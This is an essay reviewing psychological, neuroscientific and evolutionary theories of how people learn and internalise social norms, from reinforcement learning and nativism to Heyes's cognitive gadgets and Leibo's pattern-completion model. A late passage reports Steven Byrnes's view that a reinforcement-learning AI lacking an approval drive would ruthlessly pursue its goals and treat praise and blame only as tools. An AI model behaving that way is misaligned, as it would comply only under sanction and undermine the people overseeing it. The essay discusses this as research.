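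Norms that people often break are harder to explain in this way. In a town with a burglary every night, nobody is surprised by the next one, but the victims are still furious. If people got angry only when others behaved worse than expected, their anger would fade as burglary became normal. *The emergence of altruism as a social norm* (2017) acknowledges a related gap in its model, where reinforcement learners with very different initial expectations converged on a shared level of generosity. The model covers only what people expect others to do, and the paper says that experimenters would still have to measure what people think others ought to do before calling the result a true social norm.

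### Where a norm can lodge in a reward learner

*A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (2018), by the psychologists Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman, uses reinforcement learning to sort explanations of why people comply with norms. The explanations differ in which of a learner's variables the norm changes. It might change the expected consequences of an act, as when someone who tracks sanctions stays in a queue because they foresee glares. It might change the act's cached value, a stored summary of how well the act has turned out before, so that the person complies out of habit. Or it might change the reward itself, so that the person has internalised the norm and pushing in feels bad whatever follows.

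A norm could also affect which actions come to mind. A diner who never thinks of leaving without paying does not need to assign a value to that action. This resembles Joshua Epstein's idea that people internalise a norm by learning not to think about it.

Morris and Cushman suggest that cached values and rewards respond to fewer kinds of experience than expected consequences do. Gęsiarz and Crockett describe a procedure that separates cached values from expected consequences. Experimenters train rats to press a lever for sweetened water and then pair the water with a chemical that causes nausea. Rats with little training stop pressing, but rats with extensive training keep pressing even though they no longer want the water.

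Something similar could happen with approval. Suppose a teenager adopts the manners of an admired group and later comes to despise its members. If the manners are new and the teenager keeps them up only for the group's approval, they should disappear along with the admiration. After ten years, they might continue without it. This would show that the manners no longer depended on that group's approval, but not that the teenager had come to value them for their own sake.

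Andrighetto and colleagues objected that habit cannot explain flexible compliance. Cushman and Morris had offered a possible answer in a 2015 study, *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*. They found that people can select a goal by habit, because pursuing it was rewarded before, and then plan how to reach it. A guest in an unfamiliar country might try to be polite out of habit and still work out whether politeness requires clearing the plate or leaving some food. Much of what looks like commitment to a principle could therefore come from past rewards.

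Changing the reward is harder, because a learner with a fixed reward function can update only its predictions about reward. A theory that relies on feedback alone can therefore explain the first two kinds of compliance and lasting imitations of the third.

### Agreement as a reward

If people learn from others' reactions through ordinary reward learning, the brain should handle agreement and disagreement much as it handles other good and bad outcomes. Klucharev and colleagues (2009) looked for this in *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Participants rated the attractiveness of women's faces, saw what they were told was a group's average rating of each face, and later rated the faces again. Their second ratings shifted towards the group's.

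According to *The neuroscience of social conformity*, disagreement with the group raised activity in the rostral cingulate zone, which helps process conflict, and lowered activity in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with expecting rewards. The size of these responses predicted whether people would move towards the group. Klucharev and colleagues concluded that disagreement produces something like a prediction error, which corrects the person's judgement.

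Other experimenters compared agreement with a tangible reward. In *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010) scanned 28 adults who received tokens for pieces of music and learned which music two expert reviewers preferred. Agreeing with the experts activated a part of the ventral striatum that also responded when participants received something they valued. Jamil Zaki, Jessica Schirmer and Jason Mitchell asked 14 men aged 18 to 26 to rate 180 women's faces from 1 to 7 and told them how their peers had rated the same faces, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Following the Crowd*. The peers' opinions affected activity in brain regions that compute value. Zaki took this as evidence that people who conform really change their view and are not just pretending in order to fit in.

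The psychologist Cecilia Heyes cites such results, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, as evidence that people acquire norms by reinforcement learning. But activity in the ventral striatum is ambiguous. *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* points out that the region also responds to novelty and to unpleasant events, and that its activity increases when people imitate simple body movements, with no approval at stake. Researchers who looked for a signal common to social and conventional rewards did not find one. Ratings of faces and songs also differ greatly from norms, because people rarely punish strangers for having different tastes.

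A drug study gives firmer evidence about mechanism, because it intervenes on the brain's chemistry. In *Dopaminergic challenge dissociates learning from primary versus secondary sources of information*, Rybicki, Sowden and colleagues (2022) gave people haloperidol, which blocks receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward learning. Earlier experiments, in which participants' own experience was the main source of information, had suggested that dopamine matters when people learn from their own experience but not when they learn from others. Rybicki and colleagues varied whether the main source was social or individual. The commentary *The devil is in the task structure* explains that the drug affected learning from whichever source was the main one.

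This counts against a separate chemical pathway for social learning. Rybicki and colleagues changed several features of the task at once, including how noticeable the signal was and when it appeared, so it is still unclear what makes a source primary. Learning from what others know also differs from learning to please them, since a traveller can follow a local's directions without caring what the local thinks of them.

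*Benefits of social vs. non-social feedback on learning and generosity* reports an experiment that comes closer to norms. Participants decided how much to tip and had to work out the norm from feedback. Some saw happy or angry faces, and others saw ticks or crosses. The kind of feedback affected how much people tipped and how well they learned the norm, but the effects were small. When the experimenters fitted a reward-learning model to the choices, how much participants minded the cost of tipping explained the difference between the groups better than their learning rate or the weight they gave to feedback. A cross can thus teach a norm almost as well as an angry face, as one would expect if people learn norms through a general learning mechanism. However, adults may already associate crosses with disapproval from their time at school, so the crosses may not have been purely non-social feedback.

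### Whether people can learn to mind disapproval

The main objection to all these accounts is that they start with people who already mind what others think. In the food-sharing sketch, anger kept the custom going only because avoiding it mattered more to people than the food. The people in the scanners had already had many years to learn that getting on with others benefits them. A critic could accept every result so far and reply that caring about approval, which is the hard part to explain, was there from the beginning. Some critics go further and argue that people have psychological machinery dedicated to norms, a view that Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes.

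Defenders of reward learning reply that people can learn to care about approval too. A baby already finds milk and warmth rewarding and pain unpleasant. Smiling faces tend to come with milk and warmth, and angry voices with rough handling or a lack of comfort. If comfort is worth 10 to the baby and follows 60% of smiles, the learned value of a smile settles at around 6. The child will then work for smiles and learn to value whatever reliably produces them.

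The same process could explain why some people's approval matters more than others'. *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity* (2019) suggests that agreeing with a few experts may have been rewarded more in the past than agreeing with a large crowd of lay people. If so, people should value the experts' agreement more, even though there are fewer experts.

But children can also unlearn what they have learned by association. If comfort stopped following smiles, then at a learning rate of 0.1 the value of a smile would fall by half after seven smiles and to a tenth after 22. Children see that many smiles in a day, so approval would soon lose its effect unless comfort kept following it. Disapproval should keep its effect longer, because a well-behaved child seldom sees an angry face and so has few chances to learn that punishment no longer follows. On this account,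 once enforcement stops, prohibitions should last longer than duties that people perform for praise. *Learning how to behave* proposes more generally that constraints on learning make some norms easier to acquire and harder to give up, depending partly on whether they require action or restraint and on whether people learned them through reward or punishment.

Behaviourists answer the problem of backing by arguing that approval goes with many different goods, including food, help, company, work and sex, so it can keep its value when any one of these drops out. Gęsiarz and Crockett report that rats normally avoid a lever that signals very salty water, but approach it, sniffing and nibbling, after an injection that mimics salt deprivation. By the same logic, a baby who had just fed should be indifferent to smiles if they signalled only milk, but would still have reason to want them if they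 also signalled warmth and play.

Sanctioning also needs an explanation. Shouting at someone who takes your food may get the food back, but bystanders have less obvious reasons to get involved. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) partly explains their involvement by proposing that seeing others sanction an act makes a person more likely both to avoid it and to sanction it. Newcomers can then learn a norm by watching someone else get scolded. The paper also suggests that compliance may rest on a learned "sense of should", which people experience as anxiety at the prospect of violating others' expectations. A person could feel that anxiety even when alone, and might well call it conscience.

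This reply can be tested because learning by association takes time. If babies preferred kind faces, or expected others to follow rules, before they had any chance to connect these things with food and comfort, they would be bringing something that feedback had not given them. Inflexible behavior would be another sign of a prior disposition. Gęsiarz and Crockett describe animals that keep approaching a signal for food over thousands of trials, even though approaching it makes them lose the food, because the response is inborn and its consequences do not correct it. If children kept seeking smiles even where smiles reliably led to something unpleasant, past rewards would be a poor explanation.

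## The case that humans are born prepared to learn norms

Nativists hold that children are born with more than a liking for comfort and an ability to learn what brings it. The standard form of this position comes from Sripada and Stich's *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006), which proposes that people evolved two linked mechanisms, one for acquiring norms and one for acting on them.

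Suppose a four-year-old starts visiting a household where everyone takes their shoes off at the door. In Sripada and Stich's model, her acquisition mechanism detects cues that a norm is in force, such as a remark to a forgetful guest, and infers what the norm requires. This mechanism operates automatically from early childhood, and she cannot switch it off, although it may wind down after adolescence. Her execution mechanism stores the rule in a "norm database" and makes her want to take her shoes off for its own sake and to rebuke anyone who doesn't. Nobody has to reward her for complying or teach her to object. On the ladder of dispositions, she starts with both an expectation that rules exist and a motive to follow and enforce them.

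Social feedback plays a smaller role here than in Scott's theory. It helps the child learn her community's norms, but she is already motivated to follow them. Sripada and Stich doubt that punishment is the essential cue, because children learn some norms before seeing anyone punished for breaking them, and others without ever seeing them broken. Spoken instruction may matter more. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards analysed records from a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York, and found that children in both places repeatedly heard explicit rules, commands and threats.

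How the database stores norms is an open question. It might store them as sentences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if these were in a natural language such as English, infants and animals could not have norms. Sripada and Stich suggest that people may instead store vivid examples, such as hitting a defenceless child or stealing from a church collection plate, and judge new acts by their similarity to these.

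### The evidence for inborn mechanisms

Anthropologists have found norms and sanctions in all human societies, including isolated hunter-gatherer groups, and nothing suggests that they began in one place and spread. The content of these norms varies greatly. The Semai of the Malaysian rainforest forbid even insults, whereas the Yanomamö of South America prize displays of fighting bravado and often settle conflicts by violence. Almost every society bans sex within the nuclear family, but brothers and sisters married fairly often in Roman Egypt. This pattern suggests that people inherit a way of learning norms rather than a fixed list of them. Norms also govern food, sex, status and mate choice, all of which affect how many children people have, so natural selection could plausibly have favoured people who were good at learning them.

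Children learn norms early and reliably. Sripada and Stich report that between the ages of three and five they can distinguish norms from other social rules. A study of 15 small-scale societies found that much of the difference between adults' ideas of fairness was present by the age of nine. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reviews later research showing that three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and that six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish someone who has divided things unequally between two other people. Adults teach children what the norms are, but according to Sripada and Stich they rarely, if ever, teach children to be angry with people who break them.

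The last kind of evidence concerns motivation. People tip in restaurants they will never revisit and return lost wallets full of cash. A sceptic can usually invent a selfish reason for such behaviour, so Sripada and Stich rely more on economic experiments. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 people into groups of four and gave each of them 20 units of money. Each unit a player invested in a common project paid every group member 0.4 units. If everyone invested everything, each player ended up with 32 units, but a lone free-rider among three full investors got 44. Players could then spend 1 unit to cut another player's earnings by 3. The groups changed after each round and everyone was anonymous, so nobody could gain by reforming a free-rider or earning a reputation for toughness. Even so, 84.3% of players punished someone at least once in six rounds, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

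Punishers also seem to want more than better behaviour in future. In another study, people watched films about wrongdoing and chose between endings. They preferred an ending in which the wrongdoer suffered publicly and knew that this was repayment to one in which he felt genuine remorse and became a better person.

### How a costly motive could evolve

People who follow a norm that puts them at a disadvantage, even when nobody is looking, should on average leave fewer descendants than people who don't. Herbert Simon, in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), explained how natural selection could favour them anyway. He called people docile if they are disposed to be taught. Docile people learn skills and manners that they could never have worked out alone, and so have *d* more children on average. Because they cannot check everything they learn, they also absorb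 some norms that help others but reduce their own number of children by *c*. Everyone shares the benefits of this altruism, so docile people have *d* − *c* more children than others. For example, if docility adds 0.5 children and altruism removes 0.2, docile people have 0.3 more.

*Simon's Selection Theory* points out that this argument depends on the assumption that social organisations know better than individuals. Simon conceded that docile people would lose some of their advantage if others could fake good behaviour, or if people could tell exactly which norms were against their interests. Docility, as he describes it, also applies to learning to light a fire as much as to learning to help a stranger. It therefore supports the claim that people are generally willing to be taught, which is much weaker than the claim that they have a mechanism specifically for norms.

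Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, models the inherited part more specifically, as a single gene that gives people the capacity to internalise norms, meaning that society can change what they want. The capacity itself reduces biological fitness, but it lets people acquire norms that are good for them, such as hygiene or planning ahead. Gintis argues that internalisation helps even though a selfish person could copy these habits without it, because people pursue what they want rather than as many descendants as possible. When conditions change quickly, inborn wants can be poor guides to survival, so people whose wants society can reshape may do better.

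The table illustrates the model with invented numbers. The gene lowers fitness, meaning the expected number of offspring, by 5%. The useful norm raises fitness by 30%, and an altruistic norm lowers its follower's fitness by 10%.

| Has the gene? | Norms acquired | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 1 |
| Yes | None | 0.95 |
| Yes | Useful norm | 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.235 |
| Yes | Useful and altruistic norms | 1.235 × 0.9 = 1.11 |

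Once nearly everyone has the gene and the useful norm, natural selection keeps both common, because people without them have a fitness of only 1. Spreading from a small beginning is much harder. A rare carrier will almost certainly have a partner with neither the gene nor the norm. Half of their children inherit the gene, and half of those acquire the norm. If the average couple has 2 children, a couple with a relative fitness of 1.235 has 2.47, and only a quarter of these, or 0.62, have both the gene and the norm. The combination therefore dies out unless it more than doubles fitness or something else helps it spread. Gintis suggests, for example, that internalisers may tend to have children with each other. With these numbers, they would have to choose their own type about 62% of the time.

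An altruistic norm can then hitchhike on the useful one, because the same gene makes people receptive to both. Altruists, with a fitness of 1.11, still do better than people who cannot internalise norms at all, but people who acquire only the useful norm do better still. In Gintis's model, parents pass norms on imperfectly, and the wider community uses gossip, ritual and schooling to convert some of the children who missed them. Altruism lasts only if the share of children converted exceeds the share of fitness that altruists lose. If the community converts 30% of these children, a small minority of non-altruists shrinks to 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 78%, of its size each generation. If it converts only 5%, the minority grows by about 6% each generation. Even people born with the capacity to internalise norms therefore need continual social pressure to remain altruistic.

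Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated individuals who decided whether to join in collective action and whether to punish free-riders. These individuals at first cared only about material payoffs, but the strength with which they internalised norms could evolve. Internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, usually to an intermediate level. Some populations also contained a few "oversocialized" individuals who would make extreme sacrifices for the group, and a few "undersocialized" ones who were immune to norms. This variety is closer to Wrong's view of people than to the view he criticised. Internalisation evolved much more easily when groups promoted punishing free-riders, but promoting only participation had little effect.

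Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, reran the model with 121 combinations of norms, in groups of 16 over 30,000 generations. Where norms mainly encouraged punishment, more than 80% of individuals cooperated. But when the norm placed the highest value on cooperation and a moderate value on punishment, only about 3% did. A likely reason is that people who have internalised a strong duty to cooperate keep cooperating among free-riders, who then out-reproduce them. Punishment reduces the advantage of free-riding for everyone, including people who haven't internalised the norm.

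These models show that a motive to follow norms could have evolved, but not that it did. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* observes that Gavrilets and Richerson's result also assumes that individuals can already learn social norms by reinforcement. The model may therefore explain why people came to care about norms for their own sake, but not how they became able to learn them.

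### A minority with a conscience

Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, doubt that people would adopt norms clearly against their own interests as a by-product of copying useful ones, since the danger of going to war, for example, is easy to see. In their simulations, internalising norms brings no outside benefit, and natural selection can eliminate it.

In the simulation, each individual could give something up to produce a larger benefit for the group. Anyone seen defecting lost their share of the benefit, but about half of all actions went unseen, and individuals knew their own chance of being seen. If cooperating means giving up 1 unit and a share is worth 2, a sanction tracker cooperates only when the chance of being seen is at least 50%. Internalisers gradually became willing to cooperate whatever the chance of being seen, provided that most of their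 group cooperated. If most defected, internalisers drifted back towards weighing the risk of being seen, like everyone else. The internalisers were conformists who adopted whatever standard prevailed, even a bad one.

Internalisers started as 2% of the population and never became a majority, averaging between almost none and a third. They made the most difference at about 10%. At intermediate ratios of benefit to cost, cooperation above the level that random errors would produce was usually at least twice as high as in simulations that started with 2% unconditional cooperators instead. Most of the increase came from other people, because the shared benefit grew as more of the group cooperated, so anyone caught defecting had more to lose. In one version of the simulation, groups where most members cooperated stayed that way 96% of the time if internalisers made up more than a fifth of the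 group, and 76% of the time if they made up less.

Odouard and colleagues show that a few internalisers can sustain cooperation in a population made up mostly of sanction trackers. This makes it harder to infer a universal human endowment from widespread norm-following, since an observer who saw only the overall level of cooperation might wrongly conclude that everyone had a conscience.

### A more modest inheritance

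Evolution could also have produced restraint by giving people social motives that are not specific to norms. Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, model a person's choice as a balance between material payoff and four kinds of discomfort: acting against one's own idea of what is right, incurring peers' disapproval, behaving differently from peers, and disobeying an authority. They review evolutionary arguments for all four. An evolutionary argument for obedience to norms therefore does not show that people have a norm database, because a strong inborn dislike of disapproval might have been enough to produce that obedience.

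In two 2025 posts, "Social drives 2" and "6 reasons why 'alignment-is-hard' discourse seems alien to human intuitions", Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, proposes that people have an inborn drive he calls Approval Reward. This drive makes it rewarding to believe that someone they like or admire thinks well of them, and unpleasant to believe the opposite. In his account, children come to want what the people they admire approve of through ordinary learning. Because those people often approve of standing up to wrongdoers, children learn to enforce norms as well as follow them. The same drive leads people to seek status and credit.

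Byrnes argues that imagined approval can be rewarding too. Someone who finds a wallet on an empty road can imagine how a friend would react to hearing that they had kept it. With time, they may take pride in being honest without thinking of anyone else. So a drive for approval can explain some restraint even when no one will ever know. Because the drive is inborn, it would not fade the way a learned liking for smiles could.

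Some researchers expect that a powerful artificial agent would pursue its goals ruthlessly, and many people find this hard to believe because the people they know do not behave that way. Byrnes attributes much of the difference between people and such an agent to Approval Reward. An AI that learned by reinforcement, as he thinks brains do, would not have this drive unless its designers found a way to build it in. Without it, the AI would be a sanction tracker, learning from praise and blame only how to achieve its other goals. He treats current language models as a different case because they acquire many human habits by imitating text written by people who have the drive.

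Neuroscientists have not identified a circuit for Approval Reward, so the proposal remains a hypothesis. But it does show how little a nativist needs to assume is innate and specific to norms. A learner who badly wants the approval of people it admires has reason to learn their rules, even if it did not start out expecting rules to exist.

### Heyes's objections

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes gives the most detailed criticism of Sripada and Stich. She accepts most of their facts but denies that these facts point to inborn mechanisms for norms.

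All societies might have norms because they all face similar problems of cooperation and have members with similar general abilities. Nearly every society also makes containers for liquids, but people don't infer an instinct for making them. The importance of norms is also weak evidence of an evolved mechanism for learning them. Reading and writing are very important in many societies, but they are too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism for them.

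Heyes's main objection is that Sripada and Stich never show that young children know more about norms than they could have learned from their surroundings. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this kind of argument about language, claiming that children must be born with knowledge of it because they master grammar before they have heard enough to learn it. But children can learn norms without being taught, because adults constantly reveal their attitudes by getting upset or commenting on other people. Western parents looking at picture books with their children, for example, mention fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group deserve help than when discussing outsiders. Ethnographers have also found adults teaching infants to share and help. Sripada and Stich's own evidence from Kenya and Poughkeepsie supports Heyes, because children who hear explicit rules all day have plenty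 to learn from.

Early appearance alone is therefore weak evidence that anything is inborn. But Heyes's argument is also limited, because showing that children could have learned something from their surroundings does not show that they did. Researchers could compare children who hear a lot of talk about rules with children who hear little. Nativism would gain support if both groups started protesting at violations at the same age, while learning would look more important if the age varied with the amount of talk.

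Heyes argues that people can learn to enjoy complying with norms. A Victorian child who stood up whenever an adult entered the room repeatedly received smiles and attention as she did so, and eventually the feeling of standing up in that setting became rewarding in itself. This explains why she might keep standing up when nobody smiled, but if the pleasure faded after enough unrewarded repetitions, her behavior would be only habitual compliance.

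Heyes agrees that people have an intrinsic motive to punish. In one experiment, participants paid to punish wrongdoers who would never find out they had been punished, so deterrence cannot have been the aim. But she doubts that this motive is as strong as economic games suggest, because participants know that an experimenter will see what they do. Under more natural conditions, bystanders in Western countries rarely pay to punish a stranger when nobody is watching. People in small-scale societies rarely do so unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. The pleasure of punishing may not be specific to norms, since rats, mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight.

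Children and adults also tend to treat what is common as what is right. Children aged 4 to 13 learned that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music, and then disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, sometimes saying that it was not allowed. Heyes argues that a mechanism specialised for what people ought to do should not make this mistake so persistently. But most people follow most norms, so an inborn mechanism for detecting norms could reasonably rely on how common a behaviour is. Heyes replies that nativists would have to say in advance when such a mechanism should mistake common behaviour for a norm, and so far they have not.

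### Whether infants prefer helpers

Infants in their first year offer a better test than older children because they have had less time to learn from others. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When allowed to reach for one of these two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people evaluate one another's behaviour before they could have learned to. Heyes replied that infants could acquire such a preference through general learning, and cited computer models of association that reproduced the effect.

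Infants may not prefer helpers at all. In 2025 Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published a replication in which 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. The analysis included 567 of them. Among those who saw the original kind of scene, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. If even two-thirds of infants preferred helpers in this task, a study of this size would almost certainly have detected it.

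Lucca and colleagues concluded that infants' preference for helpers either is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist. Their result concerns only the hill scene, and infants might still prefer helpers elsewhere. Even a robust preference would be only indirect evidence for an inborn norm psychology. A baby could like characters who help without expecting anyone to follow a rule, just as adults can like generous people without thinking generosity is required.

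### Which nativist claims survive

The claim that people inherit social motives is the most secure, because even the critics accept a version of it. Heyes grants that evolution has made humans attend to faces and voices from birth and respond more strongly to social rewards than their ancestors did. She regards these as small adjustments to abilities that other animals share. Byrnes's Approval Reward would be a more elaborate inherited social motive, but neither proposal requires a mechanism that handles only norms.

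There is also good evidence that adults will punish wrongdoers as an end in itself. This evidence does not establish Sripada and Stich's proposal that the motive is specific to norms, or show that children have the motive without learning it. Infants' preference for helpers, one of the best-known pieces of evidence for inborn moral content, has failed to replicate, though most nativists about norm psychology never depended on it.

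The most interesting open question is where children's expectation that rules exist comes from. Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2016 that three-year-olds who saw an adult perform a single, apparently spontaneous act sometimes concluded that this was the right way to do it, and protested when someone else did it differently. The children had no chance to learn that the act was common, so a tendency to assume that common behavior is right does not easily explain their reaction. But by the age of three they had watched adults demonstrate the correct way to do hundreds of things, from holding a spoon to putting on a coat, and may have learned from this that actions usually come with rules. Heyes thinks that children learn to understand norms from other people in this way, much as they learn to read.

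## The case that culture supplies the preparation

If children learn to understand norms much as they learn to read, other people could supply the preparation that nativists attribute to genes. Heyes argues in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* that culture must have shaped the brain mechanisms skilled readers use for print, because writing is too recent for genetic evolution to have done so. She calls such a mechanism a cognitive gadget, a specialised way of thinking that children build through their dealings with others. If thinking about norms is another gadget, learners need more than a sense of reward, but they can get the rest from earlier social learning.

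### Heyes's norm gadget

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary (statements about what people ought to do). She argues that young children comply and enforce through implicit processes, which are fast, automatic and common to many animals. These processes register how often things happen and what follows them, but do not represent rules or anyone's expectations.

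A toddler learns to share because sharing brings hugs, or because she has seen another child get a hug for it. Enforcement is harder to explain, since children object to a puppet's behaviour even when it doesn't harm them. Heyes points out that people and other animals tend to like the familiar and dislike surprises. A child who has just watched an adult put a block in a box may therefore dislike seeing the puppet put it somewhere else. She has also learned that "no" and "must" make people change what they are doing, so she says them. Her protest discourages deviation even if she has no rule in mind and doesn't intend to punish anyone.

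In middle childhood, explicit thinking, which is slower and more deliberate, becomes more important. The child begins to see that people smile or scold because they expected something of her. By talking with adults and other children, she combines her general abilities to reason and to think about other minds into a way of reasoning about what is allowed or required. She also learns to interpret her own feelings. Her vague unease at failing to help becomes guilt once she understands that others expect helping. Heyes describes guilt and shame as self-punishment, which makes compliance depend less on enforcement. On this account, culture supplies the expectation that rules exist and much of the motive to follow them.

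Explicit thinking about norms varies with children's surroundings. From the age of three, children in China favour people they have seen helping others, while children in Germany start to do so at five. Western parents who use more auxiliary verbs such as "must" and "should" have children who use more of them too, although shared genes could contribute to this link. Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story but can find it when they explain the story to an adult. This is the most direct evidence that conversation matters, but it shows only that conversation helps children use normative thinking, not that conversation creates such thinking.

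The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that people have a gadget for thinking about norms, because it may be ordinary thinking about a special subject. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes (2023) concedes that he may be right but suspects otherwise, partly because people find it hard to switch off their normative expertise, just as readers can't help reading a word in front of them. If Sterelny is right, children would still learn their normative concepts from other people, but they would need less preparation than Heyes supposes.

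### Testing learned against inherited preparation

Heyes turns Chomsky's argument about language into a general test, which she calls the poverty-wealth scheme. Researchers ask how much usable information children's surroundings provide before a capacity appears. If there is too little (poverty), the capacity must depend on genes. If there is enough (wealth), children may have learned it, and researchers should check whether the capacity varies with the information available. They can compare ages, individuals or groups within a society, societies, or species.

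The scheme also separates nurture from culture. In nurture, a child works something out for herself, using kinds of learning that many animals share. In culture, what she learns depends on what other people know as well as on what they do. For example, a child can find out for herself that grabbing toys starts fights, but she probably can't learn that grabbing is unfair without someone who already has the idea of fairness.

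Heyes predicts that societies will differ in how people think about right and wrong, as well as in what they think is right. There are some signs of this. In one study, 38% of children aged 12 to 14 on Nguna Island in Vanuatu failed a test of understanding false beliefs that American children typically pass at four or five. Heyes suggests that people in some societies rely more on rules of behaviour and less on ideas about what others are thinking. Nativists would gain support if people everywhere reasoned about obligation in the same way, despite growing up with very different kinds of conversation.

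For younger children, Heyes proposes experiments on copying and protest:

| What experimenters would do | Result if children rely on general learning | Result if they have an inborn norm mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Reward children for copying outsiders or careless people | Children readily learn to copy them | Children find this difficult or impossible to learn |
| Make the puppet's different action as familiar as the adult's | Protest declines | Little changes |
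| First reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does | Children protest when the puppet copies the adult | Little changes |

The right-hand results would count heavily against Heyes's account of early childhood, but they would not establish nativism, because three-year-olds may already have learned to expect rules. To establish nativism, researchers would also need evidence of poverty of the stimulus, such as the same expectation in children too young to have learned it.

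Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) think existing experiments count against Heyes's view. Two- and three-year-olds enforce rules selectively, depending on whether the players agreed to the rule, whether the offender belongs to the group and whether the offender acted freely. Many of these experiments controlled for how familiar the actions were. Schmidt and his co-authors propose that children inherit an ability to share goals and attitudes with others, which lets them learn how "we" do things. This ability would be richer than Heyes's starting kit but not specific to norms.

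Heyes replies that such experiments are rarely designed to test one theory against another, so a simpler theory can often explain the results too. The criticism is fair, but a simple dislike of surprises can't explain why a child objects to an equally unfamiliar action in one game and accepts it in another. Heyes would have to add that the child has learned what usually happens in each game. The selective protests suggest that children represent something like rules earlier than Heyes believes, though they don't show where that ability comes from.

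### People as trained predictors

Heyes still begins with a baby who wants comfort and smiles. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) begin with an adult who already knows a culture, and their account doesn't use reward. They model a person's mind on a large language model, a network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Their simulated person acts by completing a pattern. In a typical case, it works through the questions "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", and then does what it predicts such a person would do.

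In their example, a character called Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memory supplies the facts that she is hungry and likes apples, so the network predicts that she will eat the apple, and she does. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and come to mind in many more situations. But if there were a plate instead of the banana, she would avoid eating it without a reminder, because the network already learned in training that people don't eat plates.

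Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to sanctions in the same terms. Let p(a | c, m) be the probability that someone with memories m performs act a in context c. Now add memories in which somebody did much the same thing and met with a response s. The person is sensitive to s, as a sign of disapproval in that context, if the extra memories make the act less likely:

p(a | c, m + memories of a followed by s) < p(a | c, m)

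In the account given by Leibo and colleagues, a sanction does not have to hurt. They hold that whether it conveys approval or disapproval is itself a convention that people learn.

Suppose Alice is staying with a family abroad and has a 60% chance of taking the last apple when there is one left. At dinner, another guest takes the last apple and the grandmother clicks her tongue. The simplest reward learner would learn nothing from this, because it neither took the apple nor was punished. Alice is a pattern completer, so she remembers the episode the next time there is one apple left, and her chance of taking it might fall to 20%. If she had grown up among people who click their tongues in admiration, the same memory might raise it to 80%.

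More capable reward learners can also learn from what happens to others, as even rats do, according to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. The theories' predictions differ more clearly when a sanction, such as a click, never leads to anything worse. Someone who minded clicks only as a warning will eventually stop minding them, while a pattern completer will keep responding to them for as long as it sees other people behaving as though clicks mattered.

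Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but argue that pattern completion explains these effects more simply, because it needs no separate assumption about what people find rewarding. The gain in simplicity is smaller than it seems, because the theory still depends indirectly on human appetites and fears, which have shaped everything the network has learned. For example, the network predicts that a hungry Alice will eat because it learned from text by people who eat when they are hungry.

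### How rules turn into second nature

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit norms, which they follow without being able to state exactly, such as how far to stand from someone in conversation. A new explicit norm is a memory that affects behaviour only when it comes to mind. With repetition it can become implicit, as the network gradually adjusts its weights, the internal settings that determine its predictions. For instance, someone who moves to a country where people take off their shoes indoors has to remind herself at first, but after a year she does it without thinking. Leibo and colleagues compare this process to how the brain is thought to replay recent memories during sleep and consolidate them in the cortex.

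Once a norm has become implicit, it is hard to argue away. Someone who feels obliged to give money to the distant poor may talk herself out of it by recalling that richer people give nothing. Leibo and colleagues think such reasoning rarely works on implicit norms, which change through repetition rather than reflection. Telling someone that nobody enforces an implicit norm any longer would therefore have little immediate effect.

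In a removal test, such a person would look much like the habitual complier in the earlier example. But she could lose the norm without breaking it herself, because watching others break it would gradually change her idea of what people do. Experimenters could test this by letting one group break a rule without penalty while another group only watches. If the watchers became much less likely to follow the rule, that would favour pattern completion over simple habit, though they might also have inferred that the norm had lapsed.

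### Who prepared the first learners?

If each generation prepares the next, the first generation to have norms must have had some other source of preparation. Leibo and colleagues set this question aside. They are neutral on nature and nurture, and acknowledge having less to say about how culture began or how children acquire it. An earlier version of the work, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, defends the comparison with language models as useful, without claiming that it describes how people really are.

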